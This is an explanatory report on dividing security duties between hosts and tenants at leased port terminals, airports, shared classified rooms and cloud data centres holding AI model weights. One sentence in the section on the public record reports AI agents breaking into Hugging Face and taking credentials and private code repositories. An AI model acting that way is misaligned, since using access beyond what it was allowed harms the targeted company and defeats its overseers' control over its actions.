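# Dividing security duties between hosts and customers of sensitive assets: ports, cloud providers and AI model weights

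## Hosts, customers and the assets they share

Organisations often keep valuable or dangerous things on someone else's premises. A company may run a shipping terminal on a port authority's land, and an AI developer may run its models on a cloud provider's machines. In each case, both organisations have security work to do. They have to agree on who does which part and how each will know that the other has done it.

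The host is the party that owns or runs the site or infrastructure. The customer is the party that operates there or keeps something there, and its contract may call it a tenant, lessee or client. The asset is the thing an attacker would want to take, damage or misuse, such as a container, a crane or a computer file. A shared perimeter is a boundary with more than one organisation working inside it. It can be a fence or a set of network rules and login credentials.

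Ports have had detailed international rules on dividing security duties since 2004, while AI developers and cloud providers still settle much of the division by contract. Ports are therefore a useful but imperfect comparison for data centres.

### A container terminal on leased land

A private company might lease a container terminal from a port authority. The authority owns the land, the access road and the outer gate through which every lorry enters. The company puts up an inner fence with its own gate, supplies the cranes, hires the staff and runs the computer system that records where each container is. A driver collecting a container passes through the authority's gate and then the company's within a few minutes.

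Port economists call this arrangement a landlord port. *Main Port Governance Models*, a chapter of the online textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*, describes it as one of four basic models. In a public service port, the authority owns and controls everything. In a tool port, it owns the infrastructure and equipment, and private firms handle the cargo. In a corporatized port, the authority has itself become a shareholding company. The landlord port, with its leased terminals, has become the dominant model worldwide.

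The lease usually runs for a long term. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Public and Private Roles in Port Management*, the rent commonly depends on the terminal's size and the investment it needs, and the private operator must supply the equipment. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Terminal Concessions and Land Leases* explains that the public owner keeps the property rights throughout. Details vary from port to port, and PPIAF, an infrastructure advisory body at the World Bank, notes that the rent may or may not cover the berths where ships tie up. Ownership alone therefore gives little idea of who runs a given stretch of quay, and port law has its own test of who counts as the operator, based on practical control.

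If the terminal is in the United States, two sets of rules apply to it. Both followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which raised the fear that terrorists could use a ship or a container as a weapon, as they had used airliners.

The International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, or ISPS Code, sets security rules for ships and port facilities worldwide. The governments that belong to the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea adopted it in December 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2004. *SOLAS XI-2 and the ISPS Code*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, says that Part A binds governments, port authorities and shipping companies, while Part B offers guidance on how to comply. Every ship, shipping company and port facility must have a designated security officer, who assesses the threats and then prepares and carries out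 a plan. A port facility is the part of a port where ship and shore meet, usually a single terminal, so it can exclude much of the surrounding port. In 2004 IMO and the International Labour Organization approved a separate code of practice for the wider port area. The binding rules therefore cover a leased terminal, but the access road and outer gate may fall only under the code of practice, which is not binding.

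The American rules come from the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 (MTSA), which Congress passed in response to the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush signed it on 25 November 2002, about two weeks before the London conference adopted the ISPS Code. The Coast Guard implements the Act through regulations, including 33 CFR Part 105, which covers port facilities. One stated purpose of the regulations is to align American rules with the Code where appropriate. They focus on the parts of the industry at higher risk of a serious incident, including tank vessels, large passenger ships and facilities that handle certain dangerous cargoes. Facilities prepare a security assessment and a plan with measures for each of three alert levels, known as MARSEC levels. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Port Operations Handbook* (2015), its inspectors were then visiting more than 3,200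 facilities at least twice a year.

### An AI model on rented machines

In the second case, an AI developer runs a model in a cloud provider's data centre. The provider maintains the building, power supply and machines, and employs the people who guard the doors and replace failed parts. The developer rents computing capacity, loads its model and decides which of its own employees can access it. Its engineers work remotely and may never enter the building. The type of service the developer buys determines how much of the software the provider also runs.

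The asset here is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what the model has learned (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). RAND, an American research organisation, argued in a 2024 report that weights need protecting mainly because they condense everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the prepared data and the refinements to the algorithms. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without involving its developer or paying for the training. Jason Clinton, who ran information security at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file" (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

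*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model weights, which a company can gather on a few secured servers, with know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This makes weights easier to defend in one respect, but commercial use spreads them out. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights inside a chip's memory, notes that serving a model to the public means running it on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many places at once, and that the weights stay unchanged across millions of requests. A popular model can therefore exist as identical, long-lived copies in several buildings, some of them owned by other companies.

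### What a thief would gain, and the public record

The most obvious loss is commercial. According to *CloakLM*, a competitor that obtained the weights could adapt the model or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. The developer would then lose its advantage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

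They also describe how the theft of model weights can harm people other than the developer. A developer that runs its own model can refuse requests and ban users, but a thief can remove the safeguards and lacks a legitimate company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful. No one can recall the copies once they have spread.

Estimates of the harm to a country are less certain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a rival state could use stolen weights to erase a technological lead that may be years long. Yet Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. By that estimate, a rival that stole a model already on the market would gain months. An unreleased model could be worth much more.

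As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. None of the best-known incidents of 2026 is a confirmed case either, although headlines have called some of them theft. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes an accusation that firms used networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of Anthropic's model Claude. That method imitates a model from its answers without copying its weights. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, they got in through an outside vendor's environment, with help from a person who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a third company.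 They could use the model, but nobody reported that they had copied it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, and took credentials and four private code repositories.

In January 2024, a model resembling the work of the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The weights got out without a break-in, through a company that had permission to hold them.

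A case about chip and software designs shows more clearly how long such copying can go on. According to prosecutors, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He was still an employee when he downloaded the collection in December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The judge later threw out the economic espionage counts but let seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand. Google still had every file he copied. Copying model weights also leaves the originals in place, so the lack of a confirmed weight theft is less reassuring than it sounds.

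### Four questions behind the word "responsible"

To call the port authority "responsible for the outer gate" could mean any of several things. Four separate questions hide in the phrase:

1. Who performs the measure?
2. Who can see whether it works?
3. Who must prove that it works, and to whom?
4. Who pays if it fails?

Suppose the terminal company's security plan relies on the guards at the outer gate to check each driver's papers. The port authority employs those guards, and the terminal company sees only the lorries that reach its own gate, so it cannot tell whether the guards checked the papers carefully or just waved the driver through. When an inspector visits the terminal, the company may have to defend a plan that depends on work it neither does nor watches. If a thief uses forged papers to take a container, the owner of the cargo will want compensation, and who owes it may depend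 on the lease, the shipping contract and the insurance.

In a data centre too, the party that handles an asset may not be the one that has to vouch for its security or that suffers if it is stolen. Suppose a storage drive holding a readable copy of the weights breaks down, and the provider's technician removes it for destruction without the developer present. If the developer has promised a government client that the weights are safe, it must rely on someone else's record that the drive was destroyed. If the drive is later offered for sale, the developer has lost control of its model, however much the provider owes under the contract.

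Confusing these questions leads to practical mistakes. A customer that hands over a task may assume it has also handed over the duty to prove the result. A host that passes an inspection may treat the certificate as evidence that the measure would stop an attacker. American port regulations include a related warning, which the U.S. Coast Guard reprints for its inspectors, that security plans rest on assumptions that "may not exist during an actual transportation security incident".

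### Where the port and the data centre differ

A terminal company can discover the theft of a container by counting, because the theft leaves an empty slot in the yard and the terminal's records no longer match what is there. A buyer will also eventually ask where the goods are. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place and the model running as before, so the developer has to detect the act of copying from records of who opened the file and what left the network. The cloud provider may hold some of those records.

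The difference also affects who pays. A stolen container has an invoice value and a date of loss, and the police may recover it. A developer whose weights are copied may not know when the theft happened or how many copies exist, and investigators who find one copy cannot show that it was the last.

The parties' stakes also differ. The port authority and the terminal company are guarding containers that mostly belong to others. The developer is guarding its own product, so it has a strong motive to do it well before any regulator asks. But that motive covers only its own losses, and a stolen model without safeguards could hurt people who have no contract with the developer or the provider. Ports can also endanger the public, and governments wrote the post-2001 rules to prevent such attacks, largely by keeping weapons and attackers out of the terminal. A developer must also stop copies of its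 weights from getting out through a perimeter that has to stay open to millions of legitimate requests.

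## Operational control: how port law picks the responsible party

An inspector who finds an unguarded gate at a leased terminal needs to know which organisation has broken the rules. American port law puts security duties on the "owner or operator". The federal definition in 33 CFR 101.105, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 33*, covers any person or entity that "owns, or maintains operational control over" a regulated facility, vessel or offshore installation. Operational control is the practical power to direct what happens in a place, and a company can have it without owning the land.

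Both parties to a lease can meet this definition, the port authority because it owns the terminal and the company because it runs it, so the company's control does not exclude the port authority.

The Maritime Transportation Security Act defines the owner or operator of a facility as anyone "owning, leasing, or operating" it, according to OpenJurist's *46 USC 70101*. A lease is enough under the Act, whereas the regulation requires control. A company that runs its own gate and cranes meets both tests, but one that leases a berth and leaves another firm to run it could meet only the Act's.

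The definition specifies who has operational control of a barge without a crew, but it does not explain operational control in general. A towing vessel has control of the barge while the two are attached, and a facility has control while the barge is moored there with no towing vessel attached. Attachment begins when the first mooring line is secured and ends when the last is cast off, so anyone on the quay can see when responsibility shifts. There is no such visible signal for when a lorry on the port authority's road becomes the terminal's responsibility.

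### The duties that come with the title

A separate provision, 33 CFR 105.200, lists sixteen duties for the owner or operator of a port facility. According to FindLaw, these include appointing a Facility Security Officer in writing and making sure that others can contact that officer at any time. The owner or operator must also arrange a security assessment of the threats to the site, its weaknesses and its existing protection. It must then submit a security plan to the Coast Guard and, once the plan is approved, run the facility by it.

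The security officer can have other work. The Coast Guard's final facility rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), allowed one person to serve several facilities if they were within 50 miles of each other and in the same Coast Guard zone. The officer could also delegate tasks to colleagues.

The owner or operator must also control access to restricted areas and apply the Transportation Worker Identification Credential, the federal identity-card scheme for port workers. Only an authorised cardholder may escort someone without a card through a secure area. The owner or operator must coordinate security with the ships that call, sign a Declaration of Security with them where the rules require one, arrange shore leave for crews and protect unattended vessels. When the government raises the alert level, the owner or operator has 12 hours to implement the extra measures.

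Finally, the owner or operator must tell the federal National Response Center about every breach of security, meaning an incident in which someone got round a security measure. It must also report every "transportation security incident", the regulations' term for an event that causes significant loss of life, environmental damage, or disruption to transport or the economy.

Most of these duties begin with the word "ensure", so the owner or operator need not check every card itself but must make sure that somebody does. In 2003, one commenter thought that public authorities should take responsibility for terminals, and that someone must be responsible even when no ship is in. The Coast Guard replied in the Federal Register that the owner or operator is responsible at all times. If the owner or operator changes, the security officer must put the new name in the plan and submit that part for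 approval, according to CustomsMobile.

### Lessees, landlords and the 2003 rules

The Coast Guard issued temporary versions of these rules on 1 July 2003, took comments until the end of that month and published the final rules on 22 October. It received 438 letters, and about 500 people attended a public meeting in Washington. The Coast Guard answered the comments in the preamble to each final rule, and these answers are the best record of how it understood control.

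Two commenters asked the Coast Guard to name lessees in the definition of "owner or operator" for offshore oil and gas sites, where one company can hold the lease while another runs the platform. The Coast Guard refused, reasoning in *Outer Continental Shelf Facility Security* (2003) that "the person with operational control is the best person to implement these regulations". The proposed wording would have included lessees even if they lacked that control.

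On the same day, the Coast Guard (2003) gave a different reason for the same refusal in its companion rule on definitions, concluding that the owner and the person with operational control are both in the best position to carry out the rules. This reason fits the regulation's text, which covers owners as well as those in control. Nothing in the definition supports the idea that a landlord can give up its security duties by leasing out a site, though the first reason, read alone, would suggest it. The refusal doesn't exempt port tenants either. A terminal company that runs its terminal is covered because it has control, however the lease describes it.

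Another commenter proposed defining operational control as the ability to influence or control a facility's physical or commercial activities for any period of time. The Coast Guard rejected this too. In the offshore rule it called the definition unnecessarily limiting, and in the companion rule it objected that the definition left out security activities. The second objection has some merit, since a firm might direct the guards at a site without handling the cargo. But the rejection left the test's central term without a general definition.

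In comments on the facility rule, some port landlords and tenants pointed out that several companies may lease a dock for short periods and asked whether each had to file a plan alongside the dock's owner. One commenter wanted the landlord to write a single plan that included its tenants. Another wanted the owner to be responsible for the whole facility and each operator only for the activities it controlled, because an operator had no authority to impose measures across the site.

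The Coast Guard answered in the Federal Register that where a facility consists of independent operators, each must submit its own security plan unless the owner submits one covering all their operations. It said the owner and operators should coordinate their submissions, and it promised to consider each party's responsibilities and jurisdiction when reviewing the plans.

A port authority that leases out five terminals can let the five companies file their own plans, which is the default, or take on the planning itself. The default makes sense for the cranes and inner gates, which the companies run, but works less well for the ground between the terminals. The Coast Guard did not explain in this answer whether a landlord must still file something for the common areas once every tenant has a plan.

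The Coast Guard did not give port authorities a special status. One commenter asked it to define "port" or "port authority", to treat a group of facilities as one unit and to accept port plans that state authorities had already approved. The Coast Guard declined to add the definition but offered two ways to achieve a similar result. Neighbouring facilities that share security arrangements can have a common plan if it covers the particular operations of each, and they should then appoint a single security officer. A port authority can also submit its own security programme for approval as an alternative to the standard requirements.

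### What governments keep for themselves

The federal government, rather than the terminal operator, decides how much security the country needs. According to the Federal Register, the Commandant, who heads the Coast Guard, generally changes the MARSEC level in consultation with the Department of Homeland Security. When the level rises, operators have 12 hours to provide the extra protection and must pay for it. The Coast Guard estimated in 2003 that raising the level from 1 to 2 would cost the maritime industry $16 million a day.

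Governments also approve the plans. In the United States, the Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer in charge of a local zone, does this. One commenter suggested that this officer stop approving plans and just spot-check whether facilities followed them. The Coast Guard answered that the ISPS Code requires governments to approve the plans of port facilities in their territory. It also refused to delegate approval to state or local agencies, because it wanted consistent rules that would not put any region at a competitive disadvantage.

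The government and the facility share the task of assessing danger. Several commenters argued that private companies cannot judge terrorist threats and that the government should do it. The Coast Guard agreed that public agencies would issue threat information, but said that a facility's owner or operator knows about weaknesses nobody else would notice. Where no specific threat information exists, the facility must assume that threats against its vulnerable parts will increase and plan accordingly. Each party's responsibility therefore depends on what it knows as much as on what it controls.

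### The terminal and the whole port

The ISPS Code's binding duties apply to the port facility, so each terminal has an identifiable party to hold responsible. The surrounding roads and warehouses may have no such party under the Code.

European Union law fills this gap with Directive 2005/65/EC, which extends to the rest of the port. The earlier Regulation (EC) No 725/2004 brought the Code into EU law and made some of its optional guidance binding, but like the Code, it concentrates on the port facility. Under the Directive, each member state must draw a security boundary around every port that contains a facility with an approved plan, and designate a port security authority to prepare and carry out a plan for the area inside the boundary. The member state approves the port plan, which must incorporate the plans of the individual terminals. Where a single facility covers effectively the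 whole port, the Regulation takes precedence.

A member state chooses the port security authority, which need not be the landlord or the body that runs any particular gate. EU law thus makes whoever controls a terminal responsible for security inside it, and the state's appointee responsible for the port around it.

The United States also has a wider plan, the Area Maritime Security Plan, which covers waterfront sites that need no plan of their own and threats that could affect the entire port. Public agencies and local companies contribute to it through a committee, and the Captain of the Port is the federal coordinator. American regulations treat the Captain of the Port as the "port facility security officer" described in the ISPS Code, as CustomsMobile shows, though in most countries that officer works for a terminal. In the United States, the terminal's own appointee is called the Facility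 Security Officer.

Both systems therefore cover more than the individual terminal. The European one defines the port as a unit more clearly, since every port has a mapped boundary and a named authority responsible for security inside it. An American port authority might have a large role in the area plan or little role beyond its seat on the committee.

### The argument from control

The reasoning behind the American rules can be set out in three steps:

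1. A party can carry out a security duty only if it has the power to act.
2. The operator of a terminal has that power.
3. The operator should therefore hold the duty.

The simple version of the first step is hard to dispute, because fining a company for a broken gate it is not allowed to repair does not fix the gate. But a duty can lead a company to seek the power it lacks. A terminal company that faces a fine for the state of its landlord's gate has a reason to demand repairs, or to bargain for the right to make them when its lease comes up for renewal. A large terminal company is better able to do this than a small tenant that cannot move elsewhere.

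In 2003, thirty-three commenters objected to the second step, arguing that private parties lacked the authority or expertise for the measures associated with MARSEC level 3, such as armed patrols, security on the water and underwater screening. The Coast Guard replied in the Federal Register that every state lets employers hire guards to protect their property, and that the rules did not ask companies to enforce the law. The listed measures were also only examples, and a company could hire contractors with the necessary skills and legal authority. This reply is reasonable for guards, but it helps less when the obstacle is someone else's property right, because a contractor has no more right than its client to put a barrier across a neighbour's land.

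Even if both steps are true, they show only that the operator could hold the duty. The owner may also have power, since a port authority can move a road, strengthen a quay wall or write security conditions into its next lease. The conclusion follows only if the operator is better placed to act than the owner. The Coast Guard makes that comparison with the phrase "best person" but does not defend it at length.

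The operator is better placed to handle anything urgent because its staff are on site, know the site's routines, and can double the guard at the gate within 12 hours. The owner is better placed to handle slow, expensive work that will outlast the lease. Control is therefore a good test of who should be responsible for a particular measure, but only a rough test for an entire terminal.

If the law assigned security duties only by control, a landlord could also use the lease to avoid them. It could offer a low rent to persuade a tenant to take over the right to run everything, and the duties would then fall on the tenant, even one with few staff and no money. Keeping owners in the definition guards against this, which is a strong reason to prefer the Coast Guard's second explanation to its first.

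### A road, a fence and a berth

If lorries queue on the port authority's road outside a terminal, the terminal company can turn them away at its gate but cannot search or move them while they are on the road. An operator described a similar difficulty in 2003, saying it could not restrict parking beside ships because it did not own the area where the vehicles stood, or even the area where the ships were unloaded. The Coast Guard kept the duty in place but suggested an arrangement with the neighbouring owner. It also repeated in the Federal Register that it would consider the limits of each party's jurisdiction when reviewing the plan.

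The argument from control implies that the port authority should protect the road. American law can lead to the same result indirectly. Its definition of a facility includes adjoining property under common ownership or operation, so a road that belongs to the terminal's owner may count as part of the facility, in which case the authority is answerable as its owner. If the road falls outside the facility, the area plan still covers it, and the Captain of the Port can order security measures there. EU law is simpler because a road inside the port boundary belongs in the port plan. Under either system, the terminal company would be unwise to assume in its plan that someone is watching the queue unless the port authority has agreed to do so.

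If a lease reserves all permanent construction to the landlord, and the landlord will not pay for a new fence, the terminal company that runs the site has no right to build one. American rules reduce this problem by setting a standard for controlling access and letting each facility propose how to meet it, perhaps with patrols and cameras instead of a fence. A facility that planned to build a fence in 2003 could describe it in its security plan, provided that it used equivalent measures until the fence was up.

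This flexibility lets the tenant meet its duty, but it can shift the cost from landlord to tenant. The landlord saves the one-off price of a fence, and the tenant pays for guards every year it goes without one. In the Federal Register, the Coast Guard estimated the first-year cost of the facility rule at $1.125 billion for about 5,000 facilities. It attributed 51% of that to installing or upgrading equipment, which averages roughly $115,000 per facility. The definition of "owner or operator" covers both landlord and tenant but does not divide the cost between them. The lease has to do that, and many leases in 2003 predated the rules.

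The hardest case is a berth that several companies use in turn. Each may have full control while its ship is alongside and none once it leaves. Under the default rule, every independent operator would have to file a plan for the same stretch of quay. If each change of operator also required an amendment, operators would change faster than the amendments could be filed. Someone must also be responsible for the berth when it is empty.

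Here the owner is the better choice, even though it may never handle a container, because it is the only party whose connection with the berth continues after a ship leaves. The exception in the 2003 rules suits this case, since the owner can file one plan that covers every user. The owner would still need the right to make users follow the plan, for instance through conditions in each berth contract. The law would then pick the responsible party first and the contract would give that party control, which reverses the order in the argument.

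### From gates to computer networks

Terminals also depend on software that controls which containers the cranes lift and which lorries the gates admit. The Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), a rule that took effect on 16 July 2025, applies the same "owner or operator" test to these systems. It covers owners and operators that already need a security plan under the maritime rules. The Coast Guard confirms in a set of answers that the rule adds requirements but does not cover new kinds of organisation.

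The duties closely follow those for physical security. An owner or operator must appoint a Cybersecurity Officer, assess its systems, write a plan for approval and report serious incidents. It must complete the assessment and submit the plan by July 2027, 24 months after the effective date. Access control now means locking accounts after repeated failed log-ins, requiring more than one proof of identity on many systems, limiting administrators' powers and removing people's credentials when they leave. The facility must also keep a map of its network and an inventory of what is connected to it, and store its activity logs where only privileged users can read them.

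In 2020 the Coast Guard had already interpreted the existing rules as requiring facilities to consider cybersecurity in their assessments and plans. The 2025 rule replaced that general expectation with minimum requirements. To explain why it did not leave the matter to companies' own judgement, the rule quoted a 2018 report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. A firm with weak cybersecurity can harm its customers and the businesses connected to it. Because the firm does not bear all of that harm, it tends to spend too little on protection, even if it has complete control over the system.

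The test is fairly easy to apply to a single machine. In February 2024 the Coast Guard issued a separate directive to owners and operators of Chinese-made ship-to-shore cranes, which it regarded as a cybersecurity risk. In a landlord port, the terminal company normally supplies the cranes and would have to comply. In a tool port, the port authority owns the cranes, so it would have to comply alongside the terminal company or in its place.

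A shared network is more difficult. A port authority might run the cables, main firewall and log-in system, while three terminals connect their own software to them. If a crane planner at one terminal resigns, her employer can take back her pass and close her account in its own software, but only the port authority can delete her network log-in. The terminal has a duty to remove her credentials but depends on the port authority, its landlord, to remove some of them. The same is true of the network map, since the terminal can draw only its own side of the connection and has to ask the authority for the rest.

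No single party controls such a network, so it makes more sense to assign each measure to whoever can perform it. The authority would be responsible for the firewall and the shared log-in system. Each terminal would be responsible for its own software and for telling the authority promptly when someone leaves. The authority and the terminals should write the same division into their plans. The 2003 model, in which neighbouring facilities share a plan and one security officer, would be a reasonable starting point.

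The definition helps where the port authority owns the terminal, because the authority then counts as an owner and cannot treat the network as only its tenants' concern. It helps much less where an outside technology company supplies the network. Such a company neither owns nor controls the terminal, so running the network would not by itself make it an "owner or operator", even if no one else could shut an intruder out. The test ties duties to a physical place, but the people who administer the network there may work somewhere else.

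Some port authorities also oversee airports, and one commenter asked the Coast Guard to confirm that the rule would not cover systems with no connection to the port. The Coast Guard replied that the rule applies to facilities already under the maritime regulations, which generally excludes airports. But if an attack affects equipment that falls under more than one regulator, the owner or operator must meet each regulator's reporting requirements. Several organisations could therefore have to report the same break-in on a shared system, though each saw only part of what happened.

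As with physical security, the government keeps some control for emergencies. An executive order of February 2024 allows the Captain of the Port to keep data, programs or entire networks away from a waterfront facility when this appears necessary to prevent damage. That power could cut off a dangerous connection, but the parties still need an agreement about who manages the firewall day to day. In January 2026, ports had no approved examples of such agreements to follow, because the Coast Guard (2026) was still working out how to review cybersecurity plans and was storing the ones that had arrived early.

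## Delegated tasks and retained accountability

A terminal operator can hire a guard company to check passes at the gate, but the operator must still answer to the Coast Guard if the checks do not happen. Whoever delegates a task remains accountable for it unless the law provides a way to transfer accountability too.

American port rules apply this principle to individuals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maritime Security*, a terminal's security officer who delegates duties to colleagues "retains the responsibility" for them. The *International Code for the Security of Ships and Port Facilities* (ISPS Code) has similar guidance for the officer in charge of security across a shipping company's fleet, who can delegate the work but remains responsible for ensuring it is done properly.

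The rules on shore access extend the principle to outside organisations. A terminal must give a ship's crew free passage through its site to the gate, and it may arrange for a taxi firm or a seafarers' charity to drive them. If it does, it must have a back-up, and it remains responsible for ensuring that the crew get through every time, even if the driver fails to turn up.

Governments also delegate security tasks, within limits. Under the ISPS Code, a government can authorise a specialist body to assess the security of a port facility, but the government must approve the completed assessment. A body that helped to prepare a ship's security plan cannot approve that plan, since it would be judging its own work. The guidance lets a port authority act as such a body if it has the expertise, so a port authority that leases out a terminal could assess its own tenant's security.

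### The Declaration of Security

When a ship ties up at a terminal, two organisations with separate security plans have to work together for a day or two. A Declaration of Security is a written agreement between them on which measures each will carry out.

Governments decide when ships and terminals must have one. Under the ISPS Code, a ship can also ask for one in these situations:

- The ship is at a higher alert level than the terminal.
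- A threat or security incident has involved the ship or the terminal.
- The port does not need an approved security plan.
- Governments have agreed to use declarations for that voyage or ship.
- The ship is dealing directly with another ship that does not need a security plan.

The terminal must acknowledge the request, but the binding text does not require it to agree. The terminal's security officer can also propose a declaration, for instance before passengers board or a ship loads dangerous goods.

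In the United States, the requirement for a declaration depends on the MARSEC level. At Level 1, the Code of Federal Regulations requires one only for cruise ships and for crewed vessels carrying certain dangerous cargoes in bulk. At Levels 2 and 3, it requires one for every crewed vessel that the federal vessel-security rules cover. The Captain of the Port can demand one at any level. Most ordinary visits at Level 1 therefore need no declaration. This is consistent with an IMO circular, described in Marine Link's *IMO Guidance on Security Measures* (2005), which advised that a written declaration is generally unnecessary in routine situations.

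Where American rules do require a declaration, the process runs as follows:

1. Before the ship arrives, the terminal's security officer and the ship's master or security officer discuss what security the visit needs and agree on the contents.
2. When the ship arrives, they or their representatives sign the document.
3. They put the measures into effect. Until then, no passengers may board or leave, and nobody may transfer cargo or supplies.
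4. If the alert level rises during the visit, the terminal tells the ship, and the two revise the declaration as necessary.
5. The terminal keeps a copy for at least 90 days after the declaration expires.

A ship that visits often can use a continuing declaration, which lasts up to 90 days at Level 1 or 30 days at Level 2. It becomes void if the alert level rises above the one it covers. At Level 3, each visit needs its own declaration.

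Terminals must keep copies for at least 90 days, which is short compared with the two years required for most other security records. If an investigator learns of a theft six months later, the terminal may have thrown away the record of who had agreed to watch what. The ship may still have its copy, because each flag state sets its own retention period and the ISPS Code lets a later port ask about security measures at the ship's last ten calls.

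The Code includes a model form on which the parties fill in the dates, the planned activities, each side's alert level and their contact details. Eleven lines below these details each name a security activity, with one column for the terminal's initials and another for the ship's. Initials mean that the party will carry out the activity according to its approved plan, but the form does not describe how.

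### A tanker at an oil terminal

A tanker arrives to load petrol at a privately run American terminal. The port is at MARSEC Level 2, so the two need a declaration whatever the ship is carrying. They might complete six of the eleven lines like this:

| Activity on the model form | Initials | What the party does |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to the port facility | Terminal | Guards at the gate check each visitor's identity and reason for coming |
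| Controlling access to the ship | Tanker | A crew member at the gangway checks visitors against a list |
| Monitoring the port facility, including the berth and the area around the ship | Terminal | Cameras cover the jetty and the water beside it |
| Monitoring the ship, including the berth and the area around it | Tanker | A deck watch looks out over the seaward side |
| Handling of cargo | Both | The terminal checks its pipeline and loading arm, and the tanker checks its own valves and tanks |
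| Keeping security communication available | Both | They agree on a radio channel and test it |

An engineer coming to repair a pump on a tanker passes two checks, one at the terminal gate and one at the ship's gangway. Under the ISPS Code's guidance, the terminal's security officer should not be responsible for routinely confirming the identity of people boarding the ship. The gate guards may therefore check that the engineer is allowed into the terminal but not whether the tanker's crew is expecting him. If the crew member at the gangway lets him aboard because he has already passed the gate, nobody has checked whether he is expected.

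Responsibility for watching the waterside is less clear. Two lines on the form mention the berth and the area around the ship, so both parties have signed for the same stretch of water. If a small boat approaches from seaward at night, the deck watch may see it first but be unable to intercept it, while the terminal may have a patrol boat but no camera pointing that way. The parties can attach an annex of specific arrangements to the form, where they should record who watches each side, who calls whom and who sends the boat.

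The cargo line also needs an annex. Guards can look inside a container, but petrol flows through a pipe, so a cargo check here means inspecting valves, seals and connections on both sides of the join. Two sets of initials do not establish who inspects the join itself or who can stop the loading.

Both sides remain just as accountable under the declaration. The ISPS Code gives the master ultimate responsibility for the ship's security at all times, and the terminal's operator must still follow the site's approved plan. If an intruder gets through the gate and then up the gangway, both the terminal and the tanker have failed at their own tasks.

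### Handing over part of an airport

American aviation law lets an airport operator transfer responsibility for security measures as well as the tasks themselves. Each operator runs a security programme that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has approved. Under an exclusive area agreement, an airline with its own TSA programme can assume responsibility for specified measures in a defined area, such as a cargo building and the gates leading from it to the airfield.

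The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exclusive area agreements* (2024) requires the agreement to be in writing and signed by both the airport and the airline. The agreement must include a map of the area showing every access point, describe the airline's security measures, and explain how the airline will notify the airport immediately if conditions change and what alternative measures it will take. If a storm brings down a fence, for example, the airline might post guards there until someone repairs it. A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exclusive area agreement* (2002), obliges the airline to carry out the agreement and list it in its own security programme, so the TSA can enforce the agreement directly against the airline.

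Only one airline can be responsible for an exclusive area. Zoufal, Bender and colleagues (2021) explain in *Security Regulatory Compliance at Tenant Facilities* that this airline may let others use the area but is responsible for their compliance. They found one airport where four airlines share a terminal and take yearly turns being responsible. A similar rotation could work for a berth that several shipping companies share.

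Businesses other than regulated airlines, such as aircraft repair firms, can take on security duties through an airport tenant security program. According to FindLaw, the TSA must first find that the tenant is able and willing to carry them out. The program can cover only areas that the tenant leases or has exclusive use of, and it cannot cover the passenger terminal. The airport must specify how it will monitor and audit the tenant, what penalties the tenant could face and when it would end the arrangement. The people who carry out the program formally act for the airport operator.

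Under both arrangements, the airport remains responsible for law enforcement and any security requirement it has not expressly transferred. It usually still issues identity badges, although Zoufal and colleagues found some agreements that let the tenant issue badges for its own area.

If an employee of a tenant repair firm props open a door to the airfield, the airport can avoid being found in breach of the rules. It must show that the tenant was responsible and that the airport had taken every step in its security programme to make the tenant comply, including audits.

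The rules on exclusive area agreements contain no such protection, but they leave the airport with less supervision to do because they do not require it to supervise the airline to any particular standard. Zoufal and colleagues considered it unclear whether the TSA could penalise an airport for an incident that proper oversight would have prevented, and they advised airports to keep some oversight anyway.

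Tenant programs have had little practical effect. Zoufal and colleagues found none that the TSA had approved, although two airports showed them drafts. Many airports write their own security agreements or rely on leases, neither of which obliges the TSA to pursue the tenant instead of the airport. Tenants may also lack the staff to take on much. *Security at Tenant and Third-Party Controlled Facilities at Airports* (Shoemaker, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews that most tenants have no dedicated security staff, yet at most airports they are responsible for security in their own facilities. The TSA's test of whether a tenant is able and willing therefore seems sensible, but a private lease need not include such a test.

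### Two agencies in one secure room

American intelligence agencies sometimes share a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room for classified work. An agency accredits the room by certifying that its design, construction and equipment meet a common standard for preventing leaks.

The Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) generally requires a co-use agreement when one agency wants to use another's room. Officials from both agencies must sign the agreement, which must identify the host's and tenant's responsibilities. The tenant has to accept the host's accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs. The host oversees the room's security unless both agencies agree to transfer that role.

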